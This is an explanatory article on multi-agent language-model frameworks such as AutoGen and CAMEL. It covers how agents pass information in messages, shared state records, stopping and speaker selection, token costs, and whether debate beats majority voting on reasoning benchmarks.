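# Multi-agent conversation frameworks such as AutoGen, and how reliably agents share information through dialogue

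## What it means for language-model agents to work by conversation

A multi-agent conversation framework is a software library that lets several language-model agents work on one task by sending one another messages in ordinary language. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best known, an open-source library from Microsoft Research and its university partners. Developers have used such frameworks for tasks such as programming, mathematics and question answering. The approach is attractive because people also divide work by talking, and language models handle conversation well. But what one agent has found out helps another only if it is included in a message and comes through intact.

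### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It takes text as input and returns text. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a second call has no trace of the first unless the calling program includes the earlier exchange in the new input. That input has a maximum length, called the context window. Even within that limit, responses can get worse as the input grows, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its guide *Building multi-agent systems*.

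Developers build an agent by wrapping software around this function. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this software "scaffolding". On each turn, the scaffolding assembles one long input from the agent's instructions, a description of the tools it can call (such as a file editor or a command that runs code), and the history so far. The model's output is either text to pass on or a request to use a tool. For a tool request, the scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

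In the plainest design, an agent's memory is a text that keeps getting longer. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this the context-as-state convention. Its one advantage is that nothing is deliberately discarded. But the facts that still matter may be a small part of the text, and the model has to find them again at every call.

### Three agents and one program

Suppose a client wants a program that reads a list of bank transactions and prints the total spent in each month. A developer sets up three agents. A planner talks to the client, a coder writes files, and a tester runs the code. All three may use the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools and histories. The client tells the planner that this bank writes the day before the month, so 03/04 means 3 April.

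The planner now sends the coder a message, a piece of text that one agent produces and another receives as input. The coder writes the program and sends it to the tester. A hand-off is any point where one agent's output becomes another's input, and the transcript is the ordered record of all the messages. If the planner's message leaves out the remark about dates, nothing in the coder's input suggests that there is anything to ask about. The program may well run without an error and still count the spending of 3 April under March.

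A system's topology is who can send messages to whom. *AgentsNet* (2025), a test of coordination between agents, treats it as a network in which each agent writes a separate message to each of its neighbours. The three agents here could form a chain, with the planner writing to the coder and the coder to the tester. Or the planner could be an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks to the others and collects their results. The tester's bug report would then reach the coder only in the planner's words. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the orchestrator as a bottleneck for this reason, with critical details often lost after several hand-offs. A group chat avoids the relay by sending every message to everyone, while a manager picks the next speaker, but every agent then has to reread everything.

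### Where the state of the work is kept

Later in the job, in message 6, the planner tells the others to leave refunds out of the totals. In message 9 the tester reports that the program crashes on an empty file, and in message 11 the coder answers that it has fixed the crash. In message 12 the planner reports that the client has changed its mind and wants refunds included.

No single message shows what the program should do now and what is still broken, so the agent that acts next has to work this out from the conversation. It has to recognize that message 12 cancels message 6, and that message 11 answers message 9 but the tester has not confirmed the fix. A capable model will usually manage this over a dozen messages. But each agent has to do it separately at every turn, and two agents can reach different answers without either noticing.

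The alternative is a shared structured memory, a store outside the transcript, with a fixed form, that several agents read and write. For the bank program it might look like this:

| Item | Current value | Last written by |
|---|---|---|
| Date format | Day before month | Planner |
| Refunds | Counted | Planner |
| Crash on empty file | Fix written, not tested | Coder |
| Next step | Rerun all tests | Planner |

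When the client's wishes change, the planner overwrites one cell of the record, and the coder looks up the value without having to interpret any history. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) sets up a similar record for a single agent, marking every step of a project as done, to do, blocked or cancelled, and compares this with giving the agent the raw transcript.

The two designs differ in whether the current value of a fact has a known place. Sharing alone doesn't separate them, because a group chat is shared too. A blackboard system, in which agents write to a common space instead of to one another, could fit either design, depending on whether the space holds loose messages or fixed fields. Developers also combine the two designs. In the agent teams of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, agents share a task list and can message one another directly.

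*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), which tests how well one agent continues a task that another has begun, provides some direct evidence that the form of the handoff matters. With the model GPT-5.4, agents that received a structured state scored 5.42 points higher on average than agents that received a narrative summary, and the share of tasks on which they met every criterion was 9.3 percentage points higher. However, the comparison somewhat favours structure, because some summaries lost text to a length limit, and for tasks involving files the structured version had the names of the expected output fields to work from.

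A record with fixed fields also needs the right fields. *SKILL.state* (2026), a system that replaces an agent's conversation history with such a record, assumes that everything relevant to later steps can be recorded as soon as it becomes known. If the record has no field for the date format, the client's remark about it is lost, just as it would be if an agent left it out of a message. When several agents share a record, two of them may also try to write to the same place at once.

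### CAMEL and the systems of 2023

The idea of letting chat models run a whole conversation among themselves took hold in 2023. In *CAMEL*, presented at the NeurIPS conference that year, Li, Hammoud and colleagues observed that a chat model completed a complicated task only if a person kept telling it what to do next, and that person often lacked the expertise to do so. They had a second model give the instructions instead.

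A CAMEL session begins with a rough idea and two roles. In the paper's main example the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. A third agent, the task specifier, first turns the idea into something concrete: a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades on the sentiment. The trader, labelled the "AI user", then gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer, the "AI assistant", replies to each with a solution. If $M_t$ is the set of all instruction and solution pairs up to step $t$, the next step is

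$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1}, S_{t+1})\}.$$

Here $U$ and $A$ are the two models with their role instructions, $I$ is an instruction and $S$ is a solution. Only $M$ changes from one step to the next. The models have to recover anything they have settled from $M$, so CAMEL is close to a pure case of work by dialogue.

The trading-bot conversation contains an example of what can go wrong. The assistant defines a function called execute_trade that takes three inputs and decides whether to buy or sell. Two instructions later, it defines another function with the same name, which takes seven inputs and places the order. The final code calls both versions. The AI user declared the task done, even though in a single Python file the second definition replaces the first, so the three-input call would fail.

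People write prompts only at the start of a session, for the task specifier and the two roles, and from then on the agents prompt each other. Li and colleagues named this inception prompting. The assistant's prompt forbids it to swap roles or give instructions, and requires it to open each reply with "Solution:" and close with "Next request." The AI user's prompt allows one instruction at a time and sets a fixed end-of-task marker for when the work is finished. Much of this wording is there to prevent failures that the team had seen when two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, talked to each other:

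- Role flipping: the assistant starts giving instructions and the AI user starts following them.
- Repetition: the assistant hands the instruction back unchanged.
- Flake replies: the assistant promises to do something ("I will...") and does not do it.
- Endless loops: the two agents thank each other or say goodbye indefinitely. In some conversations an agent even remarked that they seemed to be stuck, and the goodbyes went on.

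The software also cuts a conversation off if the assistant gives an instruction, if the AI user gives none for three rounds, if either agent reaches its token limit, or after 40 messages. These rules limit the damage from a failure but don't fix it. The 40-message cap limits cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length because the agents reread all the earlier messages at each turn. At 200 tokens a message, the agents write 8,000 tokens over 40 messages and reread 200 × (40 × 39)/2 = 156,000 tokens.

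On 100 tasks, human judges preferred CAMEL's solution to a single reply from gpt-3.5-turbo in 76.3% of 453 votes, preferred the single reply in 10.4%, and called the rest draws. This comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation, because CAMEL also used more computation, making many calls to the model where the baseline made one, and GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote up CAMEL's conversation as the final solution.

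Role flipping still occurred in late 2025, even though models had improved. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents, mostly customers and sellers in hotel booking, car sales and supply-chain purchasing. They counted how often an agent dropped its role and took on its partner's, such as a hotel customer that began to talk like the hotel. The rate ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Models that reason at length before they answer switched roles in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for the others. On average, the switch came at about the eighth turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 switched much less often, at 2 to 10%. The agents in the study had partly opposed interests, so the rates may not carry over to a team with a common goal.

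In tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the most effective remedy was to require each reply to state the agent's role in a separate field, which reduced the rate to about 9%. They could not test this on Google's Gemini models, one of which had the worst rates of all. CAMEL-AI, which maintains the CAMEL library, still lists guards against role flipping, infinite loops and vague responses among the features of its role-playing module.

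CAMEL was one of many projects in 2023 that had language-model agents work by conversation. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* reused CAMEL's prompts to study how agents cooperate. ChatDev and MetaGPT gave agents the jobs found in a software company, and several groups had models debate their answers. AutoGen offered a general toolkit for building all these kinds of conversation.

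### Why developers use several agents

The agents in such a system often run on the same model, so it is not obvious that three of them should do better than one. Developers have given four main reasons why they might, which are best treated as hypotheses.

Specialisation is the most intuitive reason to use several agents. Wu and colleagues argued that developers can configure one model to do many different things, so a conversation between differently configured agents can combine those abilities. A more concrete reason to divide the work is that, according to Anthropic, an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. It doesn't follow that labelling a model a "tester" makes it any better at testing.

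An agent that checks its own work has its earlier reasoning in front of it, which makes it easy to agree with that reasoning. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend a reviewer that sees only the finished code change, because its fresh context is independent, though "not automatically smarter". That independence may be limited when both agents run on the same model. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can share the same weaknesses and reinforce each other's errors.

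Anthropic presents the main benefit of running agents in parallel as coverage, since several agents can search more material than fits in one agent's context window. The job often takes longer than it would with a single agent because the total computation rises so much.

The last reason is that each agent has its own context window. In Anthropic's example, a customer-support agent needs one fact from an order history of more than 2,000 tokens. A second agent reads the history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, so the first can concentrate on the customer's problem. This works if the second agent can tell what the first will need. Anything the second agent leaves out, such as a remark about date formats, does not reach the first, even if it would be useful.

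Anthropic found that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment, it divided software development among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, nearly the same split as in the bank example, and the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the actual work. Anthropic advises dividing a job by the context each part needs, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests.

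## How AutoGen runs a conversation

When Wu and colleagues tried CAMEL on mathematics problems, it mostly failed. They blamed this chiefly on its agents' inability to run the code they wrote or use other tools. In AutoGen, programs and people can take part in a conversation alongside language models, and the order of speakers can change as the work goes on. When Microsoft Research presented AutoGen in 2023, it said the framework had grown out of FLAML, a library for automated machine learning.

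### Agents that reply automatically

AutoGen's basic unit is the conversable agent, which has a role and keeps its own record of the messages it has sent and received. Its replies can come from a language model, a person, a program or a mixture of these, so an agent may contain no language model.

All conversable agents have the same three functions:

- send passes a message to another agent.
- receive takes in a message and adds it to the agent's record.
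- generate_reply works out a response, by calling a model, running code or asking a person.

By default, an agent that receives a message calls generate_reply and sends the result back to the sender, unless a stop condition is met. This auto-reply mechanism lets two agents keep answering each other after the first message without a separate controller to decide whose turn it is.

Two ready-made agents cover the most common case. AssistantAgent gets its replies from a language model. UserProxyAgent stands in for the user: it can ask a person for input, and if it gets none, it runs any code in the message it has just received. Microsoft Research's smallest example creates one of each and asks for this year's share-price gains of the ten largest technology companies. A run of this kind goes as follows:

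1. The user proxy sends the request to the assistant.
2. The assistant calls its model, which writes a Python program to fetch the prices, and sends the program back.
3. The user proxy runs the program and replies with the output or the error message.
4. If there was an error, the assistant writes a corrected program, and the user proxy runs that.
5. Once the output answers the request, the assistant replies with the word TERMINATE and the conversation ends.

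The feedback in step 3 comes from running the program, so it is much harder to dispute than a second model's opinion. But the assistant receives only what the program prints. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, AutoGPT, an earlier single-agent system, failed all six attempts at two mathematics problems because its programs never printed the result.

Developers steer such a conversation with both ordinary language and Python. The assistant's default instructions are to fix errors and try again, to lay out its code so that the user proxy can find it, and to write TERMINATE when everything is done. Python settings control how many automatic replies an agent may give and when it must ask a person. Instructions are flexible, but the model may not follow them. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this, noted that GPT-4 followed instructions better than GPT-3.5-turbo, and advised developers to add other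 ways to catch mistakes.

A model can also start a new conversation by calling a function. In one of the paper's examples, a student works on a problem with an assistant. When the assistant gets stuck, it calls a function named ask_for_expert, which opens a second conversation between a human expert and the expert's own assistant. The student's conversation pauses until the second one ends, and only the final message comes back. This keeps the first assistant's record short, but a caveat the expert mentioned halfway through reaches the student only if the final message repeats it.

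### Getting a conversation to stop

Because the replies are automatic, the conversation needs a stopping condition. AutoGen can use a keyword, a limit on the number of replies, or both.

A model can finish the job but omit the keyword that ends the conversation. The user proxy then has no code to run and the assistant has nothing left to do, but they keep replying to each other, as CAMEL's agents did when they kept saying goodbye. This was common in a pilot study that Wu and colleagues ran on 12 tasks, such as working out the profit on a share purchase and saving it to a file. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a two-agent system solved 8 of the tasks but failed to terminate on 9, so it must have solved at least five without stopping. With GPT-4, it failed to terminate on three.

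Keywords can also end a conversation too early. One sample program in Microsoft's group chat guide for Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, ends the chat when the reviewer's latest message contains "approve", in upper or lower case. A reviewer that wrote "I can't approve this yet" would also end the chat.

A turn limit is more dependable, but it ends the conversation whether or not the work is done. In a sample conversation from the same guide, the reviewer approves an advertising slogan on the fourth turn, and the copywriter uses the fifth and last turn to thank the reviewer. The extra turn wastes little, but a limit that cut off the bank program before the tester had rerun it would do more harm, particularly if the software then handed over the last version as finished. The guide's example with a model in charge of the chat also sets a limit of four agent messages, in case the model doesn't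 end the chat sooner.

### Group chat

With three or more agents, the rule "reply to whoever wrote to you" no longer settles who should speak next. AutoGen's answer is a GroupChatManager, which repeats one loop:

```
give the task to every agent
repeat until a stop condition holds or the turn limit is reached:
    speaker = select_speaker(agents, transcript)
    reply = speaker.generate_reply()
    add reply to transcript
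    for each agent except speaker:
        agent.receive(reply)      # store it, do not answer yet
```

The comment on the last line matters, because with ordinary automatic replies every agent would answer every broadcast.

In the 2023 version, a language model usually selects the next speaker based on the agents' roles and the conversation so far. It can choose badly. Suppose the coder in the bank example writes that it will now fix the crash, but has not yet sent a new file. If the model picks the tester next, the tester runs the old program again and reports the same crash, which adds another misleading message for all the agents to read.

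A developer can have a rule in code choose the next speaker instead of the model, but rules can also fail. One rule in Microsoft's guide keeps choosing the researcher until its message contains the words "I have finished". A researcher that wrote "That's everything I could find" would be chosen again and again until the turn limit.

The 12-task pilot suggests that speaker selection matters a good deal. It compared the two-agent system with a group of four: a user proxy, an engineer that wrote code, a critic that reviewed it and an executor that ran it. The group used one of two prompts to choose speakers. One framed the choice as role play, while the other combined the roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task.

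| | Two agents | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Tasks solved, GPT-4 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Average model calls, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Average model calls, GPT-4 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |

With the task prompt, four agents solved fewer tasks than two. Wu and colleagues concluded that the role-play prompt led to more successes and fewer model calls. Their figures support the claim about successes, but the task prompt needed the fewest calls. Neither group chat had any termination failures. The differences in success were between one and three tasks out of 12, and Wu and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, so the pilot is better evidence that selection can go wrong than that any one method is best.

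The remaining steps of the loop also have weaknesses. The transcript may no longer fit in the speaker's context window when the speaker generates its reply. The broadcast guarantees only that every agent receives every message, so if the planner never mentions the date format, the other agents won't get it from the conversation.

### What the rereading costs

Take a group chat of 20 turns in which every message is 500 tokens long. The agents write 20 × 500 = 10,000 tokens. As in a CAMEL session, the speaker at turn $t$ first reads the $t-1$ earlier messages. For $n$ turns of $m$ tokens, the total amount of reading is

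$$R = m\sum_{t=1}^{n}(t-1) = \frac{m\,n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{500 \times 20 \times 19}{2} = 95{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

This count leaves out the agents' instructions and tool descriptions, which every call repeats. If a language model also rereads the transcript to pick each speaker, it reads another 95,000 tokens, so the system reads 190,000 tokens in total to write 10,000.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula because each agent processes broadcast messages only when its own turn comes. Adding an agent therefore increases the amount of processing only if it adds turns or makes the messages longer.

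Prompt caching reduces the price. The model's provider keeps the results of processing the start of an input, and if a later call begins with exactly the same text, it reuses them and charges less. Transcripts suit this because they grow only at the end. Suppose that two agents take turns and that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. From the third turn on, each speaker has to process 1,000 new tokens, which are its own last message and the other agent's reply. Over the whole conversation, 18,500 of the 95,000 input tokens are new and 76,500 come from the cache, so the input costs as much as 26,150 tokens at full price. The saving shrinks with more agents because each agent's input starts with its own instructions, so it can't use another agent's cache, and more messages arrive between its turns.

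Caching doesn't reduce the space the transcript takes up in the context window, so the speaker's input on turn 20 still contains 9,500 tokens of transcript. The standard GPT-4 of 2023 had a context window of 8,192 tokens, shared between input and output. This conversation would have run out of room by turn 17, which needs 8,000 tokens for input and 500 for output. Current models have far larger windows, but agents also send each other whole files and long error logs.

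When the window is full, either the call fails or the software must shorten the history. Cutting the oldest messages first is simple, but those often contain the client's requirements. In the bank example, the planner's remark about dates would be among the first to be cut.

### OptiGuide, from question to answer

OptiGuide is an assistant for supply chain managers. A separate program, called an optimizer, has already computed the cheapest way to get coffee from suppliers to roasteries and on to customers. OptiGuide answers questions about that plan by changing the optimizer's code and rerunning it. Wu and colleagues rebuilt OptiGuide in AutoGen with three agents, cutting the core workflow code from more than 430 lines to 100.

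The Commander is an orchestrator. It talks to the user, passes messages between the other two agents, runs the code and remembers earlier questions. The Writer writes code and explains results, and the Safeguard checks whether code is safe to run. One of the paper's examples goes like this:

1. The user asks the Commander, "What if we prohibit shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2?"
2. The Commander passes the question to the Writer, along with any useful context from earlier questions.
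3. The Writer replies with a line of code that adds a constraint to the optimizer: the amount shipped from supplier 1 to roastery 2 must equal zero.
4. The Commander sends the code to the Safeguard, which looks for malicious code and leaks of private information.
5. The Safeguard clears it.
6. The Commander runs the optimizer with the new constraint and sends the results to the Writer.
7. The Writer explains them: the total cost would rise by 10.5%.
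8. The Commander gives this answer to the user.

If the Safeguard rejects the code or the code crashes, the Commander sends the problem back to the Writer with the relevant logs. The Writer tries again, and the cycle can repeat until the user has an answer or time runs out.

The Writer and the Safeguard never write to each other. Wu and colleagues argue that this is a strength because separate memories prevent shortcuts and hallucinations. They found that a separate Safeguard identified unsafe code better than a single agent doing both jobs, but that comparison doesn't test whether separate memories were the reason. The separation also makes the Writer dependent on what the Commander passes on.

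A session that an expert programmer carried out by hand shows how much that can matter. The programmer used ChatGPT with Code Interpreter, which runs Python, to work out what would happen if roasting costs rose by 5%, and copied each version of the code into a separate safety-check prompt. The check returned "DANGER" twice before "SAFE". Since "DANGER" gave no indication of what to change, the programmer added a hint after each rejection not to alter the variables for roasting cost. In the automated version, the Commander has to pass that kind of detail to the Writer. Both methods gave the same answer, an increase in total cost from 2,470 to 2,526.5.

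The programmer got eight of ten questions right with each system, but took an average of 4 minutes 35 seconds with ChatGPT and about a minute and a half with OptiGuide. Much of the work with ChatGPT arose because it had no access to Gurobi, the commercial software that solves the optimization problem, so the programmer had to download every version of the code and run it locally. A single agent with access to Gurobi would have saved that work too.

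### Households, documents and chess

AutoGen's headline result in 2023 was in mathematics. In several other applications, an agent improved the system by adding information from outside the conversation, such as human-written advice or the rules of a game.

ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in a text-based simulated world, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. Some take more than 40 steps. In the basic AutoGen version, an assistant suggested actions and an executor carried them out and reported what happened. Using GPT-3.5-turbo, this version completed 54% of 134 tasks. ReAct, which has one model alternate between reasoning and acting, also completed 54%, but with a different model. AutoGen's assistant often treated finding an object as the same as picking it up, and then got stuck repeating itself.

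Wu and colleagues added a grounding agent that supplied basic facts, such as that you must take an object before you can examine it, at the start of each task and whenever the assistant gave the same action three times in a row. The success rate rose by 15 percentage points to 69%. However, the team had chosen those facts by studying the failed attempts to find which facts the assistant lacked. They didn't test a two-agent version with the same facts in the assistant's instructions, so the gain may come from the advice, its timing or both, and is little evidence that adding a third agent helps in itself.

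In the second case, interactive retrieval, a user proxy searched a collection of 5,332 documents and sent the assistant the passages closest to a question. If they didn't contain the answer, the assistant replied "UPDATE CONTEXT", and the proxy sent the next closest ones. This happened on about 19.4% of questions. For a question about who carried the American flag at an opening ceremony, the first passages didn't help, but a second request led to the right answer. In a version where the assistant said "I don't know" instead of asking for more passages, performance fell.

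The assistant could ask because the question called for a name and the passages didn't contain one. The coder in the bank example had no such clue, so a rule to ask when something is missing would probably not have helped.

In AutoGen's chess application, two players (models or people) wrote their moves in ordinary language. A board agent used a language model to turn each message into standard notation, then checked the move against the rules and sent back an error if it was illegal. When the team removed the board agent and just told both players to make sure all moves were legal, illegal moves disrupted the game. This was a demonstration without counts, but the mechanism is convincing. The board agent held the actual position, whereas the players would have had to work it out from the conversation.

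Without such help, AutoGen's two-agent systems did about as well as single-model methods. They tied with ReAct on ALFWorld. On 49 browser tasks from the MiniWoB++ benchmark, they succeeded 52.8% of the time, 3.6% less than RCI, a method in which a model criticizes its own output.

### From AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework

AutoGen later split into two projects. In 2024, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of the paper's authors, set up AG2 as a fork, a separately developed copy of the code. AG2 still lists the AutoGen paper as its own research. Microsoft rewrote AutoGen and released the result as version 0.4 in January 2025, according to VentureBeat.

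The rewrite had two layers. In the lower, event-driven layer, agents subscribed to particular kinds of message, and code ran when such a message arrived. The upper layer, called Team, offered ready-made arrangements such as group chat. According to Microsoft's guide for developers moving to its newer framework, the lower layer was too complex for most users, and the upper one could be too limiting for complicated behaviour.

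Microsoft (2025) announced the newer framework, Microsoft Agent Framework, in October 2025. It combines ideas from AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for building language models into business software. Microsoft (2026) declared version 1.0 ready for production in April 2026. Initially, AutoGen maintainer Eric Zhu promised in *AutoGen Update* that AutoGen would still receive critical bug fixes and security patches, but no significant new features. Since the release of Agent Framework 1.0, AutoGen's README has described the project as in maintenance mode and "community managed going forward", and it directs new users to Agent Framework.

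Agent Framework separates agents from workflows, which AutoGen had treated as one way of working. Microsoft recommends an agent for open-ended or conversational tasks, and a workflow when the steps are well defined, when the developer needs to control their order, or when several agents or functions must coordinate. Recommending a workflow for coordinating several agents is a change from AutoGen's original idea, which was to express complex work as conversations between agents. Microsoft also advises developers to write an ordinary function if it can do the job.

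In the new design, a workflow is a graph. Each node is an agent, an ordinary function or a smaller workflow, and each edge carries messages of a stated type from one node to the next. Messages travel only along these edges. AutoGen's experimental GraphFlow feature looked similar, but its edges only determined which agent acted next, and every message went to every agent.

Routing can greatly reduce how much agents read. If each of 20 agents in a chain reads only the 500-token message from the one before, they read 19 × 500 = 9,500 tokens in total, a tenth of the group chat's total. But information from early agents then reaches later ones only through the agents in between, a relay that group chat avoids.

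Types help with this only if they specify the information a message must contain. In Microsoft's examples, most edges carry plain text, so the framework can check that the coder received text but not that the text mentions the date format. If the developer defines a message type with a required field for the date format, the software can reject a message without one. As with a shared record, the developer has to think of that field in advance.

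Agent Framework still supports free conversation through group chat, one of its five ready-made patterns. In the other four, agents work in sequence, work in parallel, transfer control to one another, or follow a manager that plans and assigns the work, a pattern called Magentic. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), all five produce ordinary workflows, and developers can combine them with parts they have built themselves. A fixed order doesn't always reduce how much the agents read, because in the sequential pattern each agent still adds its reply to a shared conversation.

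Workflows can also pause for a person's decision and save checkpoints, so that a long job can resume after an interruption. Microsoft says that AutoGen's Team layer had neither feature built in. A checkpoint records the job's progress, the messages still waiting, and any values that the nodes share outside their messages. A developer can store the date format as one of these shared values, so that any step can look it up.

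## What debate and voting add on reasoning problems

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested AutoGen on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems whose hardest grade is level 5. They used AutoGen's two ready-made agents, the assistant and the user proxy, with GPT-4 as the model. The pair solved 69.48% of the full 5,000-problem test set, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. On 120 level-5 problems, 20 from each of six categories, AutoGen beat every system the team compared it with, including ChatGPT with Code Interpreter.

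One of those systems was a debate, in which one agent argued for an answer, another argued against it and a third moderated. The debate did worse than plain GPT-4 on the 120 problems. On the two problems that AutoGPT never solved, AutoGen got five of six attempts right, and the debate got none.

Only AutoGen's assistant used a language model. The user proxy ran the assistant's code, with a symbolic algebra package installed, while GPT-4 on its own had to do all its calculations in words. So discussion is not an obvious explanation for AutoGen's lead.

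### Running code and talking about it

*MathChat* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) came close to separating the effect of writing a program from the effect of dialogue. GPT-4 solved 28.69% of 1,192 level-5 problems when it simply replied, and 37.67% or 39.60%, depending on the prompt, when it wrote one program and never revised it. With MathChat, in which it worked with a user proxy much like AutoGen's, it solved 44.71%. A single program accounts for 9 to 11 points of the gain, and the back-and-forth for at most another 5 to 7.

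The exchange may account for little of even that remainder. MathChat solved 61 more problems than the better of the two single-program prompts, and 51 of them were in algebra, where GPT-4 had done slightly worse writing a program than answering directly. MathChat's prompt let the model decide whether to use Python. On a sample of 300 problems, a version without that choice solved 118, compared with 134 for the full version and 110 for the better single-program prompt.

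MATH now leaves little room to measure improvement. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 published methods in one codebase under equal conditions. A single call to Qwen-2.5-72B, a model that anyone can download, solved 82.4% of its MATH problems, and the same model in AutoGen's design solved 81.4%. Today's leading models are far stronger. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes GSM8K, a set of school word problems common in debate research, as generally easy, and also uses problems from AIME, a much harder competition.

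### Debate, round by round

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that many later studies use. Several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' full replies and is asked to answer again, using them as additional advice. Developers can repeat this step for any number of rounds.

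In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems.

1. In round 1, agent 2 finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answers 595. Agent 1 sets up the wrong equation and arrives at 225 by trial and error.
2. In round 2, agent 1 accepts that there are 140 rubies, but subtracts 35 from the emeralds as well and answers 560. Agent 2 keeps its answer.
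3. In round 3, agent 1 reads agent 2's solution again and changes its answer to 595.

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo and two rounds. They gave the agents 100 arithmetic problems and 100 from GSM8K:

| Method | Arithmetic | School word problems |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
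| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

On the word problems, debate's four-point lead over voting is within the margin of error. Its 13-point lead in arithmetic is much harder to attribute to chance. But debate also used at least twice as many model calls as voting, and later comparisons at equal compute have been less favorable to debate.

Debate also raised scores on factual questions, from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Du and colleagues left out the voting baseline for their factual tests because they considered the individual answers hard to compare. The biographies they also tested are hard to compare, but agents can easily vote on a multiple-choice question.

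Some debates produced a right answer that no agent had started with, which a vote on their initial answers could not have done. In one, the agents had to work out how long a computer takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if it restarts 40% of the way through, spends 20 minutes on updates and has to begin the download again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes, because it counted only the rest of the file after the restart. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered 100, but its reply mentioned that the whole file takes 100 minutes, which was the figure missing from ChatGPT's sum. In the next round ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 and got the correct answer, 160.

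### What a vote gives without discussion

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$P = \binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.683.$$

If five agents each have a 60% chance of answering a two-choice question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time, although no agent has learned anything from another. With 25 such agents, the figure is about 85%. Researchers call majority voting self-consistency when the votes are repeated samples from one model.

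The calculation depends on independence, which copies of one model rarely have, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Here are three ways for each agent to be right 60% of the time:

| How the agents' errors are related | One agent | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the same 60% chance on every question | 60% | 68.3% |
| All five give the same answer half the time, and are independent otherwise | 60% | 64.1% |
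| Each is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the rest | 60% | 57.7% |

In the last case, voting does worse than a single agent. The group is almost certain to get the easy questions right, but on the hard ones the common mistake usually wins the vote.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared single agents with a majority vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, single agents averaged 78.8% and the vote scored 80.3%. If the agents' errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 93% of the time.

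In arithmetic, single agents averaged 81.4% and the vote scored 99.0%, above the 95% that the formula predicts. Wrong sums tend to differ, so two matching right answers can be enough to win. If no two wrong answers matched, a vote among five agents that are each right only 40% of the time would still be right about 66% of the time.

### Why talking may leave the odds unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why debate might add nothing to a vote. They model each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own, so an answer that many agents give becomes more likely next time.

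Say that every agent starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each has a 60% chance of being right. Among five answers, three on average are right, so the average urn after one round has nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. In general, if an urn holds $A$ balls, a share $p$ of them right, and the agent sees $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, the expected share afterwards is

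$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}] = \frac{pA + pn}{A+n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The share can still change in any one debate, rising to 11 out of 15 if all five agents are right or falling to 6 out of 15 if all five are wrong. These changes cancel out when averaged over many debates.

The theorem concerns each agent's belief, not the final vote, which can become slightly less accurate. In this example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion and 67.5% after one round. The agents have identical urns after that round, so a run of bad luck in it affects all of them.

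The result holds when an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents connected in a line or a ring may not, although Choi and colleagues found that debates in a ring behaved almost the same way in practice. If the agents differ but all read one another, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale as long as every agent starts with the same number of balls.

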